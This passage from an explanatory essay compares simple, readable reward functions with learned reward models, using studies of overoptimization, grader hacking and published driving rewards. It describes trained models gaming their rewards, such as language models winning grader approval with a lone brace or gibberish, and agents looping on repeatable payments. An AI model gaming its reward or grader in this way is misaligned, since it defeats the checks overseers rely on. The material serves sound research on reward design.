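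One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered at much larger n. Averaged over many questions, though, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the formula

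gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence from the original language model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. If α stays the same, halving β therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which they interpret as a steady gain in robustness. In reinforcement learning, where the formula is d(α − β log d), the same α fitted proxies of every size, so the larger ones did better only because their β was smaller. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Enlarging the language model rather than the proxy, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

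*Helping or Herding?* (2023) suggests how large the effect can be. It trained language models against groups of reward models in three sizes, with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With scores averaged within each group, lowering the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 raised the final score from 2.15 to 2.48 for the largest reward models but cut it from 1.50 to 0.04 for the smallest, which looks like overoptimization.

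A possible reason is that small models rely more on crude cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as answer length, and in that respect they behave like a short written rule.

### Limits of the size result

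Newer work confirms that larger judges help, but shows that size isn't sufficient. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They agreed with the reference judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the writers trained with them were worse in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and writer each had 4 billion parameters, the writer's rating peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge. With the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues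 used another AI model as the reference judge, and a limited follow-up with a different one was inconclusive.

Size can also matter less than how a reward model was built. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models from several families on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the reward model. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than models with 3 and 8 billion in most categories. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across model sizes.

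The amount of preference data also limits how well a learned reward model works. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

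It is also doubtful how far these findings apply to readable rewards. Even the smallest proxy in Gao and colleagues' study had 3 million parameters, so nobody could read it. The larger proxies imitated the gold model better, and there was weak evidence that proxies of different sizes are equally robust if they predict its preferences equally well. If so, robustness depends on accuracy, and increasing a proxy's size is one way to improve accuracy. The set-up also favours large networks, because the objective they had to imitate was a large network. If the true objective were a short rule, a short proxy might match it perfectly.

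A reward can also be accurate and still train a language model poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a reward that ranked every answer correctly but gave them similar scores. Language models trained on it did worse than those trained on less accurate rewards, because small differences in score provide little to learn from.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. It reports that the general quality of a language model's answers got worse when the only reward in one stage of training was a rule that checked whether the answers obeyed explicit instructions. A badly written reply to "write a summary within 300 words" earned the full reward as long as it was short enough.

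For models that reason before answering, the researchers then combined the rule with a learned reward model of 72 billion parameters. An answer that failed the rule still got 0, but one that passed got 1 plus a bonus of up to 1, based on the reward model's score. With the combined reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of instruction-following rose from 45.5 to 83.3, while its score on a test of general quality fell only from 89.9 to 86.3. This is good evidence that a readable rule can be too simple. However, the problem was that the rule didn't measure quality, and a longer list of formatting checks would have had the same problem.

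### How much a shorter reward can lose

The main theorem doesn't show that simple rewards are worse than complex ones, because its proof doesn't depend on the length of either reward. A reward of any length, even a 10,000-line program, is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does.

Measuring how much harm a proxy can do distinguishes between proxies better than a yes-or-no test. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], so the true return is at most 3, and the robot can clean each room with any probability. The table shows the largest possible drop in true return while the proxy return rises.

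| Proxy | Rooms included | Largest loss approaches |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0.9] | 3 | 0.1 |
| [1, 1, 0] | 2 | 1 |
| [1, 0.1, 0.1] | 3 | 1.8 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 2 |

All four proxies are hackable, but hacking the first could do the designer very little harm. The third is worse than the second even though it includes every room and the second leaves one out, so the number of terms in a proxy is a poor guide to its safety.

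These numbers still provide a sound argument for longer rewards. The largest loss is at least 2 for any reward that mentions only one room and at least 1 for any that mentions two, but a reward that mentions all three can bring it to 0. When a reward leaves out something that matters, the largest loss has a minimum above 0 that no choice of weights for the remaining terms can lower. Extra terms can lower that minimum, but the designer benefits only if the weights are good enough.

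### Pairs that training never visits

The definition also counts reversals that training would never produce. Under the proxy [1, 0, 0], a robot that starts out cleaning nothing will learn to clean the attic, and its true return will rise from 0 to 1. The reversal requires a robot that already cleans the bedroom and kitchen to clean the attic instead. That could happen if the robot has limited time, but the proxy alone doesn't cause it.

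Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a pair is hackable even if the only policies the proxy underrates are brilliant ones that no training run would find. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change. They are more worried about simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return. An agent may learn these early, which encourages people to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as training continues.

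They also write that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking", which fits Pan and colleagues' results. One of their suggestions is to ignore reversals that lower the true reward by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the proxy [1, 1, 0.9] would pass and the other three in the table would still fail. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar tolerance for errors in an agent's model of its environment, and proves that no reversal exceeds it if the agent plans over a short enough horizon.

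Another suggestion is to weight each reversal by the probability that it comes up in training. This would be closer to what a designer wants to know, but that probability depends on the agent's starting behaviour and the training method, so nobody could calculate it from the two rewards alone.

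## The case that simpler rewards are less exploitable

The robot that cleans only the attic has a poor reward because of an error of omission, meaning that the reward leaves out something that matters. But it rewards nothing except a clean attic. A reward learned by a neural network can also give accidental high scores to worthless behaviour that nobody wanted or even imagined. The argument for simple rewards is that they have few parts, so there are few places where accidental high scores could go unnoticed.

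### How accidental high scores arise

Suppose a designer of the docking robot scores four recorded contacts with the dock, at speeds of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres per second. The true reward is minus the speed, but the designer gives scores of 0, −0.09, −0.21 and −0.30, so the middle two are slightly off. The designer could turn these scores into a reward by fitting a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, or a cubic curve, which has four and can pass through every score exactly.

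| Speed | Designer's score | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | none | −0.61 | +0.21 |
| 1.0 | none | −1.02 | +4.95 |

The cubic curve fits the data better, but it gives the robot a high reward for ramming the dock. Its extra flexibility lets it fit errors of 0.01, and those errors become very large away from the data.

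With slightly different errors, the curve could have bent down instead of up and given fast contacts far too low a reward. That would have done little harm, because the robot avoids them anyway. Optimization moves the agent away from accidental low scores and towards accidental high ones. When a neural network has dozens of inputs, its data leaves out a vast number of situations. Even if the network's errors there are as often low as high, a thorough search will tend to find the high ones.

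### Learned rewards that pass their tests

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in simulated robots. They treated each task's hand-written reward as the true objective and used it to label 52,326 comparisons between recorded runs. The runs came from a well-trained agent with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from the comparisons, then trained a new agent on that reward.

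| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (touch a target with a robot arm) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding (bring food to a patient's mouth) | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching (scratch a patient's arm) | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing agent higher than the successful one, so the failures came from the reward and not from poor training of the agent.

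In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed happened to be slightly correlated with reward in the recorded runs, so the network learned to reward it slightly. Spinning took the speed far beyond anything in the data, and the slight reward became a large one. The hand-written reward can't contain this mistake, because it has terms only for distance and effort. Removing the inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward improved performance drastically.

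Removing inputs didn't help in Feeding, where the network learned the wrong relationship for a relevant input. In most recorded runs, the spoon approached the patient from the front, so the network learned to reward a low signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of a short distance. The robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. A short program can contain the same kind of mistake, such as the docking program's use of signed velocity.

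Tien and colleagues also found that a larger reward network fit the recorded runs slightly better than a smaller one but generalised worse to the behaviour that training produced. They measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward, where zero means the two are equivalent. On the kind of behaviour in the recorded runs, the distance was 0.210 for the larger network and 0.233 for the smaller one. On the behaviour that training produced, it was 0.707 for the larger network and 0.598 for the smaller one.

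This work only partly supports Bewley and colleagues, who cite it as a reason to prune reward trees because more capacity raises the risk of such confusion. With 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to produce worse agents. With 52,326 comparisons, performance in Feeding rose steadily with network size, while in Reacher it rose and then fell below the smallest network's level. Gao and colleagues, who had a great deal of data, found that larger reward models withstood more optimization. Extra capacity probably helps when the data cover what the agent will go on to do, but otherwise leads the model to learn more accidental patterns.

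The itch-scratching task supports simple rewards more directly. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce an agent that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers gave the network a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. The inputs already contained all the information needed to compute this feature, but the network hadn't learned to combine it.

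These experiments don't show that a short proxy is safe, because the hand-written reward was the true objective by construction. They also show that learned rewards can fail by leaving something out. When the researchers hid the food from the reward network in Feeding, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

### Fourteen weights instead of three billion

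Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built a reward for language models that is partly readable. An existing language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 named features, such as whether it is factually correct, detailed enough or too long. The number of words or word fragments in the answer is a fourteenth feature. The reward is a weighted sum,

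score = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ₁₄r₁₄,

where each r is a feature's rating, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each λ is its weight. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best predict people's choices between pairs of answers, using the formula

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

In one version, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factual accuracy. Only 14 numbers depend on the preference data. The standard reward model in the comparison was a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same data.

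Go and colleagues tested directly for accidental high scores. They trained two copies of each kind of reward, the standard model and the weighted sum, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used the first copy to pick the best of n answers and the second to score the winners. If a high score is an accident of one set of comparisons, a copy trained on the other set is unlikely to repeat it. As n grew, the scores of the two standard models moved further apart, while those of the two weighted sums stayed much closer together.

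Another experiment tested for overoptimization the way Gao and colleagues did, using an existing reward model as the true objective. The table shows how closely the true score followed the proxy score as n grew. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rose together at every step.

| Proxy | Correlation on first dataset | Correlation on second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
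| Weighted sum, features rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard reward model, based on Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The two Flan-T5 rows give the fairest comparison because both proxies use the same underlying language model. The GPT-3.5 version had an easier test, with at most 16 answers to choose from, while the others had up to 256. Even picking the best of 256 answers is light pressure compared with a long run of reinforcement learning, which this study didn't include.

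It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the weighted sum. In a separate test, another AI model compared the answer each method ranked best of 16 with a randomly chosen one. On the first dataset, it preferred the Flan-T5 weighted sum's choice 74% of the time, against 59% for the standard model's. A single helpfulness rating, with no weighted sum, reached 71%. Go and colleagues suspect that the standard model had too little training data, and a neural reward model trained on a much larger collection reached 83%. The study is therefore good evidence for fitting only a few numbers when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that a short sum is safer than a well-trained network.

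### Why DeepSeek used rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, is the best-known example of choosing a simple reward over a learned one. The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rules. One checked whether the answer was correct, by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. The other checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

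DeepSeek says that it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It adds that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The rules it used instead held up over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, during which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

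For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company also wanted helpful and harmless answers to general questions, which no simple rule can check. It used neural reward models to score these answers, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It gives the example of a run in which the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

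This is useful evidence from a very large training run, but it isn't a controlled comparison. DeepSeek used the rules and the neural models on different tasks, and the tasks that suit rules are the ones where success is easiest to define. The rules also had a drawback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because neither rule rewarded readability. DeepSeek later added a third rule that rewarded a higher proportion of words in the right language. This kept the language consistent but made coding slightly worse in a test on a smaller model.

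*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by a program if at all possible. It argues that a policy can find the flaws in a learned approximation, whereas a known computation lets people reason about what they are training the model towards. It accepts that open-ended helpfulness mostly needs a learned reward.

### Rules and neural graders on the same problems

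Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the controlled comparison that DeepSeek's account lacks. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they trained a language model on mathematics problems with different graders, each of which checked whether an answer matched the known solution.

More than 99% of the answers the rule-based graders accepted were correct. But they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, usually because the answer was in an unexpected format, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers as the models got stronger and the problems got harder. Rejecting correct answers that the rules don't cover wastes those answers, but it gives the model no worthless behaviour to exploit.

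The researchers then let a small neural grader reconsider the answers that the rules had rejected. The results depended heavily on which neural grader they used:

- With rules alone, the trained model's average score on six mathematics tests peaked at 55.0.
- With an off-the-shelf language model as the second grader, it peaked at 57.3.
- With a version of that language model fine-tuned for grading, it peaked at 55.6 and later collapsed.

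Fine-tuning had made the second grader more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 rounds of training, the model began giving answers that the grader wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. The reward rose sharply while the number of correct answers fell.

Two further results complicate the case for rules, because they suggest that the danger comes from particular kinds of neural grader and not from every grader that a person can't read. The off-the-shelf grader was also easy to fool, and accepted meaningless symbols about 24% of the time in a direct test, but the model never learned to exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't strong enough. A neural grader that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning resisted nearly all the tricks, and they saw no sign of hacking when they trained a model on it.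 Models trained with Raychev and colleagues' verdict-only judges also wrote better than models trained with judges that reasoned first.

Whether a grader errs toward generosity or strictness may matter more than how often it errs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied a task in which a model must cite reasons for a decision and a program can compute the true reward exactly. Before any training, the study measured how far several flawed graders departed from that reward. One that looked only at the decision was no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Another, which judged whether the cited reasons were sufficient, ranked 20.8% of such pairs wrongly. In every repetition, training on this second grader led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and a different generous grader led to even worse hacking. A simple rule can also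 be generous, particularly when it checks code, so a short grader isn't necessarily a strict one.

### When a readable sum has unreadable parts

One objection to Go and colleagues' method is that only the weighted sum is readable. A person can see that factual accuracy has a weight of 0.187, but a language model with billions of parameters scores each answer's accuracy. Accidental high scores could therefore come from the features instead of the formula that combines them. The objection is weaker for the docking robot, whose speed and distance come from a simulator or a sensor.

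Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria. A language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one, using identical rubrics. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the judge's newly credited criteria a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

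| Questions | Rejected credits with weak judge | Rejected credits with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So the objection is largely right. The rubric was equally readable in both cases, but the weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Training a larger model instead didn't change the pattern.

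Splitting the reward into named parts still helped show where the errors were. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. Writing a separate criterion for each thing might remove many of these errors, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. A weighted sum of bounded ratings also limits how much a single misjudged feature can add to the total. That protection fails if one trick fools the judge on every feature, as a lone opening brace might.

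Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that better judging didn't solve. With the strong judge, models that graded by the rubric rated the trained model's answers above the original model's, but models that graded overall quality without the rubric rated them lower. The trained model had gained mostly on criteria about completeness and the presence of certain content. Its answers had become less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics hardly covered those qualities. Even after the researchers had removed most of the accidental high scores, the rubrics' omissions were enough to make the answers worse.

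### Which error dominates

Some people distrust simple rewards because they leave things out, and others distrust complex rewards because they can reward unintended behavior. Both can be right, because omissions and accidental rewards respond differently to optimization pressure.

Suppose a language model's answers vary in two independent qualities, a and b, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true value of an answer is a + b. A short reward counts only a. A long reward counts both a and b but also mistakenly adds 10 to one answer in every thousand, regardless of quality. The table shows the average true value of the answer that scores highest out of n under each reward.

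| Answers to choose from, n | Short reward | Long reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.21 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.13 |

With up to 100 answers, the long reward does better because it covers more of what matters and few answers trigger its accidental bonus. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer gets the bonus, and an answer that does nearly always wins. The long reward recovers slightly at 10,000 only because several answers then get the bonus and the best of them wins.

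The short reward is safe here only because choosing a high a doesn't lower b. If each extra unit of a came with two fewer units of b on average, selecting by the short reward would yield answers worth −1.54 at n = 10 and −3.85 at n = 10,000. The shared resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems creates this kind of tradeoff. Omitting a quality from the reward is harmful when that quality trades off against a rewarded one, and accidental high scores are harmful when the search is wide enough to find them. Neither condition depends only on the reward's length.

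Short rewards aren't necessarily safer under heavy optimization pressure. Pan and colleagues' traffic proxy was short, but it became harmful only once the agent was large enough to exploit it.

A fair comparison would test a simple and a complex reward with the same true objective, the same preference data or hours of design work, the same agent and the same amount of training. It would measure the true objective at several levels of optimization pressure, because a single level could favour either reward. It would also use more than one kind of true objective, since Tien and colleagues' short formulas favour short rewards and Gao and colleagues' gold model favours large ones.

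The aircraft experiments by Bewley and colleagues come closest to testing this argument. They tested reward trees of about 20 leaves against neural networks, with 1,000 comparisons for each, on the same three tasks and with the same kind of agent. They measured how much less return each agent got than one using the true reward, as a percentage of the loss from acting at random. The median losses on the three tasks were 12%, 4% and 5% for the trees, and 0%, −3% and 1% for the networks. A negative loss means the agent did better than one using the true reward. The trees' disadvantage tended to shrink when there were fewer comparisons or when the comparisons contained more errors, as one would expect from the argument for simple rewards.

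The networks performed slightly better, but both kinds of reward kept receiving comparisons that involved the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent had found an accidental high score, the next comparisons could have corrected it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when designers freeze a network and then optimize against it for a long time, which is the situation DeepSeek was trying to avoid.

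## The case that exploits of a readable reward can be foreseen

A readable reward may be just as exploitable as a neural network and still be the better choice, if its designer can find the exploits before training starts. An agent's return depends on the rewards and the visit counts, and the designer can learn only the rewards by reading the reward function. But to show that an exploit exists, the designer needs only one bad behaviour that the agent could carry out and that scores higher than the intended one. They can work out the visit counts for that behaviour and calculate its return by hand, without knowing the visit counts of the agent that training will produce.

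A designer can also score an imagined behaviour with a neural network if they can produce the right inputs, but it is much harder to learn about whole classes of behaviour that way. A designer who reads that a reward function gives +1 for every situation in a box knows the reward for all of them, including those nobody has recorded.

### A speed penalty that never slows the robot

The linear reward for gentle docking was −1.0 × distance − 0.1 × speed. Linear rewards push the totals of their features towards a corner, so the designer can check, for each feature, which way its weight pushes the total and what in the task stops it.

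Suppose the robot starts 2 metres from the dock and drives at a constant speed v, with rewards added up per second and no discounting. The trip takes 2/v seconds at an average distance of 1 metre, so the distance term comes to −2/v. The speed term comes to −0.1 × v × 2/v = −0.2. The v cancels because speed added up over time is the distance travelled.

| Speed (metres per second) | Distance term | Speed term | Total |
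|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | −0.2 | −20.2 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| 1.0 | −2 | −0.2 | −2.2 |

The speed penalty therefore gives the robot no reason to slow down. Multiplying its weight by ten lowers every total by the same 1.8, and in a run of limited length, a large enough weight would only stop the robot from setting out. Only the motor limits v, so the designer can expect the robot to hit the dock at top speed.

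Here the designer can use the check to predict the behaviour itself, which is the third grade of prediction. This is possible because there is only one sensible route to the dock and the designer knows the motor's limit.

### The worst way into the best leaf

For a tree, the designer can list the leaves and ask what is the worst behaviour that still earns the best one. Suppose a delivery drone should lower a parcel to a doorstep on a cable, keeping its rotors away from people:

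- Is the parcel within 1 metre of the doorstep? If no, the reward is 0.
- If yes, is the drone at least 3 metres up? If yes, the reward is +1. If no, it is −1.

The path to the best leaf tests the parcel's position and the drone's height. It doesn't test the parcel's speed or condition, so a parcel dropped from a great height earns the full reward. The designer now has a list of features that training could distort, which is the second grade.

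To predict the behaviour, the designer also has to compare the good and bad ways of reaching the leaf. In a 100-step run, the flight might take 40 steps, lowering the parcel another 30, and dropping it only 2. Lowering it then leaves 30 steps in the best leaf, and dropping it leaves 58, so the designer should expect broken parcels. If both ways took equally long, their returns would be equal, and the designer couldn't tell from the tree which to expect.

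Two of the trees in Bewley and Lecue's experiments would have failed this check. One gave its highest reward in some places outside the food area, and the other gave a high reward near the ground at any vertical speed.

### Payments that repeat

With code, the designer can go through the payments and ask whether the agent can undo each event and earn the payment again. This program is for a warehouse robot that has to put five boxes on a shelf:

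```
def reward(event):
    if event == "box_placed":
        return 1
    if event == "order_complete":
        return 10
    return 0
```

The robot can take a box off the shelf and put it back, which leaves everything as it was and pays 1. Suppose this takes 4 steps, shelving a new box takes 10, and the run ends when the order is complete or after 200 steps. Without discounting, the returns are:

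| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Shelve all five boxes | 15 |
| Shelve four, then lift and replace one until time runs out | 44 |
| Shelve four, lift and replace one 37 times, then shelve the fifth | 52 |

The last behaviour completes every order, but very late, so the robot's success rate would look perfect. Subtracting 1 whenever the robot takes a box off the shelf leaves the loop with no net reward, much as potential-based bonuses do.

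This check reaches the third grade when the environment has one obvious loop. A richer environment may contain dozens, which leaves the designer with a list of candidates but no firm prediction.

None of the three checks can predict when in training the exploit will take over, which is the fourth grade of prediction. Deng and colleagues needed earlier training runs to forecast that.

### A tree that rewarded facing away from the goal

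The RoboCar task gives the fullest example of people using a readable reward to explain what an agent did. A car has to get round four obstacles to a goal. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm grew a tree from the comparisons of 62 people, and agents trained on it sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no attempt to. The tree had these rules:

- Within a distance of 1.16 from the goal, the car gets the highest reward. Within 5.84, it gets a smaller positive one.
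- Further away, it loses reward for leaving a corridor between y = −1.64 and y = 1.68, where y is its vertical position on the map.
- Inside the corridor, it gains reward if the goal is more than about 125 degrees off its heading, and loses reward otherwise.

The car starts at y = 0, facing right. If the goal is behind it, the car can collect reward by driving straight ahead. One agent did this in an episode near the end of its training, and the episode's score on the learned reward was still among the agent's top 10%.

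Bewley and Lecue traced both faults to the recordings that people had compared. Goals on the right were easiest to reach, so most successful cars stayed in the corridor. Many successful cars also turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck facing it. A rule against touching obstacles would have captured the real difference, and it isn't clear why the algorithm didn't find one.

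The researchers made this diagnosis after training, when they already knew that the car drove straight ahead and therefore which branches to look at. The tree was final before these agents started training, though, so anyone could have read it then. The best leaf correctly rewarded reaching the goal, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. But a reader who went through all the positive leaves would have found one that rewarded the car for facing away from the goal, which few designers would accept.

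That would have been a success at the first two grades. The behaviour was harder to foresee, because the leaves near the goal gave more reward than the corridor did. The agent failed partly because it had learned by episode 50 of 1,000 to avoid the leaves with negative rewards, and then explored too little to settle on the better ones.

### Arithmetic on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a reader can learn a lot about a reward function without training an agent on it. They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return for three simple drives: arriving safely, crashing halfway, and staying parked.

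For example, a reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the other lane or onto the pavement, and 0.00002 for total collision damage, which equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501.

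| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout task | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Junction task | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. For the other two, Knox and colleagues worked out how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. The junction reward pays 1 for arriving and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step. If the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, driving scores higher than parking when

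0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) > −1,

which means that p must be above 0.835. A car that crashes on one trip in seven would still score higher than a parked one. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate, and still match a parked car.

We can tell from these sums that the rewards rank some drives wrongly and that collisions are the feature to worry about, but not that a trained car will crash on purpose. Arriving safely scores highest under all three rewards in the table, and in CARLA's case a collision also ends the run, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published results, but they suspect that the designers had already found such loopholes by trial and error and adjusted the rewards to remove them. One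 of the seven rewards that favoured crashing came from a racing video game, where nobody expects real-world safety.

Mild collision penalties have a practical purpose, because an agent that still drives badly might learn from a realistic penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking, and not just outcomes. In the racing game, the designers reported that the car kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line.

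Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including these two for such bonuses and for misranked drives. Others test for missing features and for features that count the same outcome twice. Most require only the reward and some knowledge of the task, but the check for learned loopholes starts from a trained agent's behaviour.

The reward formula was rarely enough for the arithmetic, which also required the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten publications fully described the reward, the discount factor, the time step and the ending conditions, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

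### Checking weights against a list of inequalities

Comparing a few drives can reveal a flaw in a reward, but it can't show that the reward has none. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under strong assumptions, it is possible to show that a linear reward has no flaws.

Suppose a robot on an island can reach its goal by walking over six white cells, or by crossing two white cells and swimming through one blue cell. A person's true weights are −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue one, so the robot should walk. Walking involves four more white cells and one fewer blue cell. A robot with other weights will therefore also walk if

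4 × (white weight) − (blue weight) > 0.

| White weight | Blue weight | Result of the formula | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −50 | 46 | Walks |
| −1 | −10 | 6 | Walks |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | Swims |

The second robot's weights are wrong, but they do no harm here. A full test contains an inequality like this for every state and every pair of a best action and a worse one. Each inequality compares the discounted feature totals that follow from the two actions if the robot then does what is best under the true reward. Once the list is computed, anyone can check a set of weights by multiplication, without training a robot. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and in one island task two comparisons between routes were enough.

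A reward that passes the full test leads to no exploits in that environment, and none of the other checks can guarantee that. Brown and colleagues also show that watching the robot can't provide the same certainty, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. This is probably the best theoretical argument for being able to see the weights.

The assumptions are demanding, however. The tester must know the environment and the true weights, and the robot must always choose the best actions under its own reward, which real training doesn't guarantee. The true reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features as the proxy. The test can catch a proxy that omits one of these features, since that amounts to giving it a weight of zero, but it can't catch the omission of a feature that nobody listed.

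In a looser version, people compare pairs of recorded drives instead of writing down their weights. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulation. When a program with a known reward made the comparisons, the best tests classified every reward correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot in which real people made the comparisons, accuracy was 72%.

### What experts do with four numbers

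These methods help only if people use them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The agent is in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger.

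The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Although such a reward is very easy to read, 53% of the participants submitted one whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. The share of rewards that worked fell from 83% when the food and water were in adjacent corners to 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant chose these numbers:

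| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The participant's ranking of the four states from best to worst looks reasonable. But the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, and a loop check shows why. An agent that keeps drinking gets about 0.3 per step. The food can be nine steps away, and even if the agent gets there without becoming thirsty and then eats for ten steps, the round trip averages only 0.13 per step. The agent earns 2.7 on the way out and 10 at the food but loses 9 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps.

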